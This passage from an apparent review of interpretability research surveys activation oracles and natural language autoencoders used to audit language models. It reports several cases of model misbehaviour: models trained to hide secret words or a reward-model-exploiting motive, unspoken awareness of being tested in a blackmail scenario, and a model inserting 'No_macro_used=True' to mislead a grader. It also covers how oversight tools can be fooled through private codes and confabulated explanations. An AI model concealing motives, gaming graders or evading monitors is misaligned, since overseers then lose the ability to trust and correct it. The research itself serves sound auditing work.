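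The gap was wider when the models had to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a hint. The copy was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. But the copy could have done this without reading the target's internal states. It would tend to make the same choice as the target, so it could have answered the question without the hint and reported the result. An untrained Qwen3-8B was right only 9% of the time, so the model needed training to explain itself in this way.

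### An oracle that learned not to read

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at finding what that model hides. An auditor might train an oracle this way because activations are easier for it to read when they are similar to those it was trained on.

They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Some versions gave helpful clues, and stricter ones learned to refuse attempts to elicit the word. The researchers trained a separate oracle on activations from each version, using the same training tasks, and another on activations from the original Qwen3-8B.

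The results below are for models that gave clues and were fine-tuned only on Taboo data. They are averages over the five words and several kinds of prompt.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These scores are much higher than the 21% in the original Taboo test, partly because the activations came from the models' replies. Some replies contained clues, so recovering the text could help all of these oracles. The failure of the oracle trained on the same word is more striking because it missed the word even when the text hinted at it.

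Training on any of the secretive models reduced accuracy somewhat, from 94% to 71%. The further fall to 35% is specific to the secret word. For all five words, when the model being read was giving clues, an oracle trained on a model that hid the word ranked it much lower than the original oracle did. The differences were smaller and less consistent for the stricter models, which were harder for every oracle to read.

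The researchers also made a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", and both oracles read the same activations as it gave clues. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model assigned a probability of 0.011 to "leaf", while the one trained on the "moon" model assigned 0.069. For "moon", the leaf-trained oracle assigned 0.239 and the moon-trained oracle assigned 0.143. Each oracle was worse than the other at reading the word from its own training.

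The oracles more likely learned to ignore a constant signal than inherited a tendency to keep the secret, though the experiments don't test this directly. According to the paper's description of the training, every oracle started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and only the activations came from the secretive models. Activations from the "leaf" model carry a trace of "leaf" even when the text has nothing to do with leaves. An oracle that let this trace affect its answers would do worse on its training questions, so training would teach it to ignore the trace.

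### Whether the hidden word was still there

The oracle trained on the original model usually found the secret word, so the word was evidently still readable from the target's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the activations of the oracle that failed to report the word, to see whether the information had reached it too. When the target gave clues, probes near the end of that oracle identified the secret word from the five options about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes did almost equally well on the oracle trained on the original model.

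The probes' accuracy may overstate how much information about the word remained. Each probe was trained and tested on activations from the same ten secretive models, so it could have learned to recognize the model rather than the word. Most probes were 100% accurate when the targets' replies were neutral, fixed phrases such as "I understand", which fits this concern.

Another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers removed only the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers (18 to 23 of 36). The probability of the secret word rose for all five words, by a factor of 1.5 to 3; for "wave", it rose from about 0.13 to 0.37. Removing the changes to the first six layers instead brought the probability close to zero. Some information about the word must therefore have reached the oracle, and training had changed the middle layers in a way that made the oracle less likely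 to report it. The experiment used only 20 prompts per word, and the recovery was partial.

The failing oracles gave little sign that their answers were wrong. When the "leaf" model gave clues, the oracle trained on it assigned an average probability of 0.86 to its top answer but only 0.28 to "leaf". The oracle trained on the original model assigned 0.80 to its top answer and 0.63 to "leaf". Bauer and colleagues suggest keeping only answers on which repeated samples agree, but this could still keep a confident wrong answer.

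The study covers one base model and five artificial secrets, so the effect may be weaker for secrets that develop in ordinary training. If an earlier version of a suspicious model exists, an auditor can train the oracle on it, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Otherwise, the auditor might have to start the oracle from the suspicious model itself. The oracle could then also inherit that model's training to keep the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this risk.

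## Natural language autoencoders and how they are trained and used

Activation oracles are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, and the wording of a question can suggest its answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs without being asked a question. During training, a description gets a high score if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

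### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target processes ordinary text, and its weights stay fixed. The verbalizer receives one of the target's activations, h, in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing h. It writes an explanation, z, and the reconstructor predicts h from z alone. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model that ends at the layer h came from, with a trained linear map added at the end. In most of the experiments, that layer was about two thirds of the way through the target.

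With AR(z) for the reconstructor's output, training tries to minimize the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average is over many activations and the explanations the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so an explanation doesn't have to convey how strong the activation was.

They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE, where h̄ is the average activation:

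FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and a reconstructor's error is 0.15, its FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

At each training step, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary gradient descent to get closer to the true activations. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a series of separate words and a gradient can't pass back through the choice of a word. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead, which makes explanations more probable if they earn a high reward. For the open-weight models they used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each explanation with the others written for the same activation.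 The verbalizer's objective is

reward = −log(reconstruction error) − β · D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from their values at the start of reinforcement learning. β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the penalty keeps the explanations fluent.

The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by about the same amount. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

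### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even to be in English. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The final versions show little sign of this. If they relied on a code that depended on exact wording, changing the wording would lower the FVE sharply. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, and the gap in FVE between the original and altered explanations did not widen during training.

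The verbalizer could also copy the target's input into its explanation, and the reconstructor could then compute the activation from that text. It can't copy the whole input, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, but explanations do sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether explanations become more informative as the FVE rises. On five tasks with known answers, such as inferring traits of a user, scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification task. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full input text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores don't show that the explanations contain privileged information.

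### What the warm start teaches

An unmodified copy of the target produces nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the researchers give the verbalizer a *warm start*. They cut off passages at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce this list from the target's activation at the last token before the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

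Opus 4.5 sees the passage but not the activation, so it has to guess what a language model would represent at that point. When one passage about Korean court history breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Opus writes in its summary that the word "Joseon" has to be completed before anything else can follow, which is a sensible guess. The prompt tells Opus to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

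The verbalizer therefore learns Claude's ideas about how language models think while it learns to read activations. The summaries are short paragraphs with bold headings, and this style persists throughout later training. Habits of content could persist too. The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases. They did not study these carefully, but they tried to limit them by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, since Claude has less reason to speculate about an assistant's motives when no assistant is present.

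The penalty for drift helps to preserve these habits. Let AV₀ be the verbalizer just after the warm start. For a fixed reconstructor, a standard result in reinforcement learning gives the probabilities that maximize the objective:

AV(z | h) ∝ AV₀(z | h) · error(z)^(−1/β)

Suppose AV₀ is 100 times more likely to write a conventional explanation than a strange one, but the strange one halves the reconstruction error. At β = 1, halving the error doubles the odds of the strange explanation, so the conventional one is still favored by 50 to 1. At β = 0.1, it multiplies those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the strange explanation is favored by about 10 to 1. AV₀ has already learned to read something from the activation, so it isn't a pure prior. But if an accurate explanation is very unlike anything Claude would write, the verbalizer will adopt it only if it greatly improves reconstruction.

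*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, raises the question of what happens if Claude's roughly 500,000 guesses are themselves confabulations. If the explanations depended entirely on these guesses, researchers could discard the autoencoder and ask Claude. The rise in fraction of variance explained (FVE) during reinforcement learning shows that the verbalizer learns something beyond imitation. But a verbalizer trained only to imitate summaries of the text already reaches about half the final FVE, so a description of the text must provide much of what the reconstructor needs.

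### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and test whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second with "a starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line. The explanation of Opus's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits, which suggests that Opus plans the rhyme too.

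The experiment had four steps:

1. Take the explanation at the line break and change "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout.
2. Pass the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtract one result from the other: Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).
3. Add this difference to Opus's activation at the line break, and nowhere else: h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.
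4. Let Opus write the second line.

The explanation also contained phrases that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". These phrases appeared in both versions, so their effects should mostly cancel in Δ. The experiment therefore tests only the claim about the rabbit.

Once α reached 0.5, Opus stopped writing "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. The researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one that compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

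This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it first appears, because a researcher could probably get a similar Δ without the verbalizer, by writing one sentence about rabbits and another about mice and passing both through the reconstructor. The result shows that the reconstructor can produce a direction that changes Opus's output, but not that the verbalizer found a plan, since steering toward "mouse" might change the rhyme whether or not Opus had planned one.

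The researchers also tried *direct patching*, in which they replaced Opus's activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, rescaled to the original length. This did not change what Opus wrote. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. Direct patching did work on Haiku 3.5, where it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. Whether an explanation describes something the model uses can therefore depend on which layer researchers read.

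### Changing a reward into a penalty

A second experiment used an edit that did not contain the desired answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the explanations of its activations.

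The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token of the system prompt, averaged the resulting differences over five explanations, and added the average to Opus's activation at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit only changed whether even numbers were good or bad, a general push toward certain words doesn't easily explain the result. The result is therefore better evidence than the couplet that the explanation described something Opus used.

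However, the behavior is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected whether Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

In a third case, Anthropic gave Opus an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code-running tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it used the tool. *Attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was reading the problem, and they affected the answer more than the tool's result did. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy, not that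 it had planned to deceive. Even this weaker reading is uncertain, because a confabulation would also look like a single mention at one token.

### Replies in Russian

While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about a personal crisis and mentioned vodka, and Opus replied in Russian. Explanations of the activations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

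They then counted the languages mentioned in the explanations for five such conversations, in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the language Opus switched to long before Opus used it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so a general tendency to mention foreign languages can't explain the result. The verbalizer receives one activation at a time and not the later reply, so it didn't infer the language from that reply.

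Opus seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The discovery of the faulty training data is unusually good support for an explanation, because the data lies outside the model and the search could easily have found nothing. It confirms the explanation's general theme, but not each statement. The verbalizer might also have inferred "Russian" by itself after recovering the English text from an activation. Anthropic usually starts its verbalizers from early versions of the Claude model under study, and this one's starting weights may already have been trained on the faulty examples. That would not have mattered for finding the faulty data, since the inference would have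 come from the same training, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know what the target model represented at that moment.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them, because it may behave differently in real use. Developers usually look for signs of recognition in what the model writes, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, and in one transcript its written reasoning showed no suspicion of the scenario. Yet an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

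To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus's side of each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the model's 97% of the time.

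They applied the measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. On 10 of them, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested, and on seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

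The researchers used transcripts from real use as controls. The rate was below 1% on Anthropic's chat website and 4% (2 of 50 transcripts) for its coding tool, Claude Code. Both of those Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations. The researchers treat 4% as a rough noise level, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations with rates just above 5% don't clearly exceed it.

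The measure is also sensitive to rare mistakes, because a transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If 1 in 1,000 explanations mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Mistakes in 6 of every 1,000 explanations would be enough to produce a rate of 26%. Real mistakes are probably not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

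The measure can also miss awareness that is certainly present. In the blackmail test, Opus's own text expressed suspicion more often than the explanations did. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling few tokens from long replies. But even explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it, and the researchers leave this question for future work.

### Making the model more or less suspicious

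Nobody can directly observe whether Opus represents that it is in a test, so the researchers tried to raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure moved in the same direction. Their first check was to compare tests with real use. For the second, they computed steering vectors from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. Adding these vectors to Opus's activations increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them decreased it.

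The increase mainly shows that awareness that researchers add can appear in the verbalizer's output, much as in concept injection. The decrease is more informative because subtracting the vectors should have made no difference if the verbalizer mentioned tests regardless of what the activations contained. At least some of the original mentions therefore depended on information in the activations. In earlier data covering nine alignment evaluations, six had almost no awareness to remove. On the other three, measured awareness fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more.

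For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four candidates it was. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The rewriting probably changed how suspicious Opus was, but it also changed the text. One excerpt that the researchers list as a sign of awareness, "Consistent with swebench task format", describes the text. A verbalizer that recovered the gist of the task could have recognized the benchmark from its own knowledge, even if the target had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than if they had asked Opus a follow-up question about the whole transcript, because the verbalizer has only one activation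 to work from. A stronger test would follow the PersonaQA design and use a target that had never learned about the benchmark. If the explanations still named the benchmark, the name must have come from the verbalizer.

The researchers conclude that autoencoders can detect unspoken awareness, but they don't take the rates literally. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that Opus believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and the rule of one explanation in 50 is arbitrary. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They also don't claim that other methods, such as linear probes, would fail. Their conclusion is reasonable if "awareness" means that the activations contain information distinguishing tests from real use. The checks don't show that Opus identifies the situation as a test, or that doing so affects its behavior.

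### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Anthropic had previously trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden goal. Language-model training often uses a *reward model*, which scores replies according to what people are expected to prefer. The researchers trained Haiku on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to replies that advise people to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

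In the new experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models; listing the habits was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted to match their own judgments on 22 reports.

According to Anthropic, agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found explanations that described this as an instance of known reward-model bias. The autoencoder helped agents connect the individual habits to a common cause, but it did not help them find more of those habits.

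The agents could not search the training data, and the autoencoder's training texts did not include the invented documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already been trained on those documents. The verbalizer could therefore have produced the information from memory, like the verbalizers that had learned the invented facts in PersonaQA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest that the training draws out knowledge the model already has.

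One result indicates that the activations matter too. The output of an autoencoder trained at a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models and sometimes even named the Oxford study. The output of one trained two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Both autoencoders started from weights containing the same knowledge, and an earlier study with different tools had also found features for reward-model bias only at the earlier layer. A direct test would be to feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer and count how often its output still mentioned the Oxford study.

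For an auditor, it may not matter whether the clue came from an activation or from the verbalizer's weights, since both point to what the model learned. The experiment also eases one worry about copying a suspicious model, because the target had learned to conceal its motive and a verbalizer that started with the same weights could still reveal it. The more practical limits are that about six in seven attempts failed and the test covers only one artificial motive. When agents could search the documents from the model's initial training, they found the answer easily and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

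### Which claims are more reliable

Explanations regularly contain false claims about the input text. To find out which kinds of claims are more reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for ordinary texts with the Opus 4.6 autoencoder. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text. Haiku made some mistakes, and the results cover only claims that the text can confirm or contradict.

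Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but cite a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims had some connection to the text. We would expect this pattern if the activation supplies the subject and the verbalizer's prior supplies the details, as happened with the pictures reconstructed from brain scans. But some of the difference may arise because a vague claim is true of many texts, so it is more likely to be true by accident. Checking each explanation against a different text would show how much of the accuracy comes from vagueness.

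Repetition is another sign that a claim may be true. The researchers generated explanations for the last 10 tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for themes that recur across tokens and try to confirm them by other methods. But a false detail can also recur if the text's topic reliably leads the verbalizer to produce it.

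The researchers also tested whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. These patterns held only on average, so the test is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

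The result for related false claims helps explain why training doesn't remove them. If an explanation names the wrong Korean king, the reconstructor can still infer from the name that the text concerns Korean court history, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward than it would by leaving the name out. Contradictions may also increase the reward, because two incompatible guesses can together indicate a subject better than one, even though at least one must be false. When the researchers rewrote explanations to make them coherent, partly by removing claims that contradicted each other, the FVE dropped substantially.

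With more training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while the quality of the writing declined. If false claims contributed nothing to reconstruction, the added training should have gradually removed them. On three open models, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

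Auditors most want statements such as "the model suspects a test", but these can't be checked against the text. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Explanations of its activations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. The line is misleading whatever the model intended, so a verbalizer that recovered the code could have inferred the motive rather than read it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list the verbalizer's ability to make such inferences as a limitation, and add that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement.

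### Cost and use in monitoring

An explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, and they can't apply the method to everything a model writes during training. Auditors must choose which parts to read and may miss the relevant ones. Anthropic has used autoencoders selectively in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Outside researchers can try the method on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, through the website Neuronpedia. In their announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) warn users about confabulation and invite proposals for reliable tests of the explanations.

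Interest in reading activations has grown because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it out, so developers can learn less from reading what they write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. Lindsey also says that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that monitor activations directly has become more urgent.

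## Tests of whether the autoencoders' explanations are true

Before developers rely on natural language autoencoders for monitoring, they need to know whether the explanations are true. Training gives little assurance of this because a true explanation and a false one earn the same reward, apart from the penalty for unusual wording, if the reconstructor produces the same activation from both. An explanation can therefore contain false claims and still allow the reconstructor to rebuild the activation.

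In July 2026, two months after Anthropic released the method, researchers began to publish tests of how often this happens.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pick out an internal state without correctly explaining what the state does. In their example, one clause of a description links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and a second claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor. Deleting the second clause, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only if it changes the reconstructed activation. Even then, the score depends on the new reconstruction, not on which claim is true.

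Researchers can tell these versions apart with an intervention. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then replaced the internal features for Texas with features for California. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it was using those features to work out the state.

Šekrst and Geld also propose a weaker reading of the steering experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" and Claude Opus 4.6 chose odd numbers more often. They accept that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about the reward. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may have reacted much as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain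 outputs, and each would respond to the steering in the same way.

The experiment supports only the weaker reading. But an auditor may need to know only that Opus's choice depends on a reward it never mentions, whether or not "belief" is the right word.

Their general argument is most convincing for claims about what a state does, which reconstruction can't test. But reconstruction can provide some evidence about what an activation contains. If an activation represents a suspicion of being tested, the words "suspects a test" help to identify it, so removing them from the explanation should increase the reconstruction error. Only experiments can show how closely the reconstruction score follows the truth of the explanation in such cases.

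Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and treating the explanatory part as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. They suggest an intervention that requires few resources, in which researchers edit an explanatory clause and, if the reconstruction changes, steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. But this check has the weakness they found in the reward experiment, because the edited content may change the model's behavior regardless of what the original state was doing.

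They are especially concerned about people who know the method only from the announcement, in which Anthropic writes that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". A regulator might treat an explanation as testimony, or take the absence of a worrying explanation as proof that the model is not concealing anything.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much each claim matters to the reconstruction. The test changes one claim c in an explanation z to an incompatible alternative and computes the drop in the score r:

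drop = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction that is no closer to the original activation than to an unrelated one. A claim counts as mattering if the score drops by more than a threshold.

Dingeto applied the test to a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. On web text, the explanations scored 0.84 on average. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% mattered at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

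The edits have to be precise. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims appear about seven times as important as they were. The final results use a different model, which changed only the intended claim in 99.3% of its edits.

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score responds weakly even to content the activation holds. In one control, the score identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. An explanation may also state a claim twice, so changing one mention can leave enough clues for the reconstructor. A claim that doesn't matter to the reconstruction may still be true. The audit shows that a high score is very weak evidence for any particular detail, not that 98% of the details are false.

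The score seems to depend on the general meaning of an explanation. Paraphrased explanations kept 89% of the score, but masking the content words left only 4%. Many of the details may not have been available to the verbalizer. A linear probe on the same activations recovered the gist of the text more accurately than specific facts (18% against 6%, after correcting for chance). Probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so this doesn't prove that the details were absent.

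Dingeto tried to fix the verbalizer by rewarding it for claims that matter. The training score rose, but a separate audit showed no improvement, apparently because the verbalizer had only rearranged its sentences. Generating five explanations and having a judge pick the most truthful one lowered the rate of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### Private codes

Nobody has a complete list of what an activation from web text contains, so Dingeto built small artificial worlds in which the truth is known exactly. In one of them, a small transformer learned from 120,000 stories that follow a template with five blanks: a person, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The autoencoder read an activation from a point after the first three had appeared but before the last two, yet it confidently filled in all five.

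In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, but changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor had evidently learned to use the false words as signals. Dingeto calls such wording a *private code*, and it appeared in all five runs of standard training.

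To test whether the codes were private to each pair, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output. In the blanks that carried codes, 53% to 89% of the claims had mattered to the original reconstructor's output, but only 8% to 23% mattered to the new one's. True claims continued to matter, so the drop was probably not just because the new reconstructor was worse.

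The swap also distinguishes private codes from errors that carry information other reconstructors could use. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king would help any reconstructor with knowledge of Korean history, but if "mirror" stands for "compass", only a reconstructor trained with that verbalizer could decode it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for codes by paraphrasing and translating explanations, and found little sign of them. Their test would probably miss a code of this kind, because a paraphrase of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror. But Dingeto's evidence comes from tiny models with a small, fixed vocabulary, so it doesn't show that large autoencoders use such codes. Replacing the reconstructor of a released autoencoder would test this directly.

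### Training the target to stay readable

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the verbalizer. In this method, called RECAP, small linear predictors read the target's activations during its training and try to predict content that the developer has chosen in advance, such as the object in the story. The target then minimizes

total loss = language-modeling loss + w · predictors' loss

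where w sets how much readability counts. The target therefore learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read.

In the artificial worlds, autoencoders trained on the new targets stated the chosen content correctly nearly 100% of the time, and no private codes appeared. They still invented the parts of the story that had not happened yet. Language-modeling loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability than before.

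The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words to keep readable, which raised the model's loss by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. A new verbalizer's statements that one of these words had occurred were right 44% to 46% of the time, up from about 6% without RECAP. Most of these statements were therefore still false, although the activations held the information. A probe was more reliable. Given one true and one false statement from the verbalizer, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

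Keeping 512 words readable increased the model's loss by a substantial 0.14 to 0.20 nats. When Dingeto continued to train the model without the predictors, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, though using the predictors at every tenth step preserved much of it. Words outside the chosen set became no easier to check. RECAP also doesn't show that the model uses the readable content, and replacing that content barely changed Pythia's behavior.

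For auditing, the main limitation is that someone has to choose the content beforehand, but auditors often look for motives that nobody anticipated. A verbalizer also adds little for any chosen content that a probe can read reliably.

### Starting from false descriptions

An autoencoder's training begins with Claude's guesses about a language model's internal states. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested what happens when these guesses are false. They told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely untrue, then trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on them in the usual way.

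After supervised training, the autoencoder that started from false guesses had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one that started from ordinary guesses. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap, raising FVE to 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the explanations into claims and checked each against the text. It judged only 0.7% of the claims true for the first autoencoder and 7.6% for the second, so autoencoders with almost the same FVE can differ about tenfold in how often their claims are true.

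Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. One is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another autoencoder only on the part of Claude's guesses that describes the end of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in Dingeto's private codes.

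They also tested whether arbitrary opinions would persist through reinforcement learning. They added a sentence to the end of each of Claude's guesses saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to write it too. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead included a love of Carthage throughout its descriptions, 9% of the explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Space in an explanation is limited, so training replaces words that reveal nothing about the activation with more informative ones.

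This is reassuring about slogans but less so about the biases that matter in safety work. Suppose Claude guesses that a model suspects it is being tested whenever the text resembles an exam. That guess carries information about the text, so reconstruction could reward the verbalizer for repeating it whether or not the target suspects anything. The experiments don't address this case, and they cover only one small model, with a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used.

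### Useful explanations with mostly unsupported claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, by Lek, Xia and colleagues, tests whether an explanation is useful separately from whether it is true. To test usefulness, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash an explanation without the source text and asked it questions about the text. To test truth, they gave the same model both the explanation and the text, and had it split the explanation into claims and label each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The model ignored predictions of later text and claims about the target's hidden computation.

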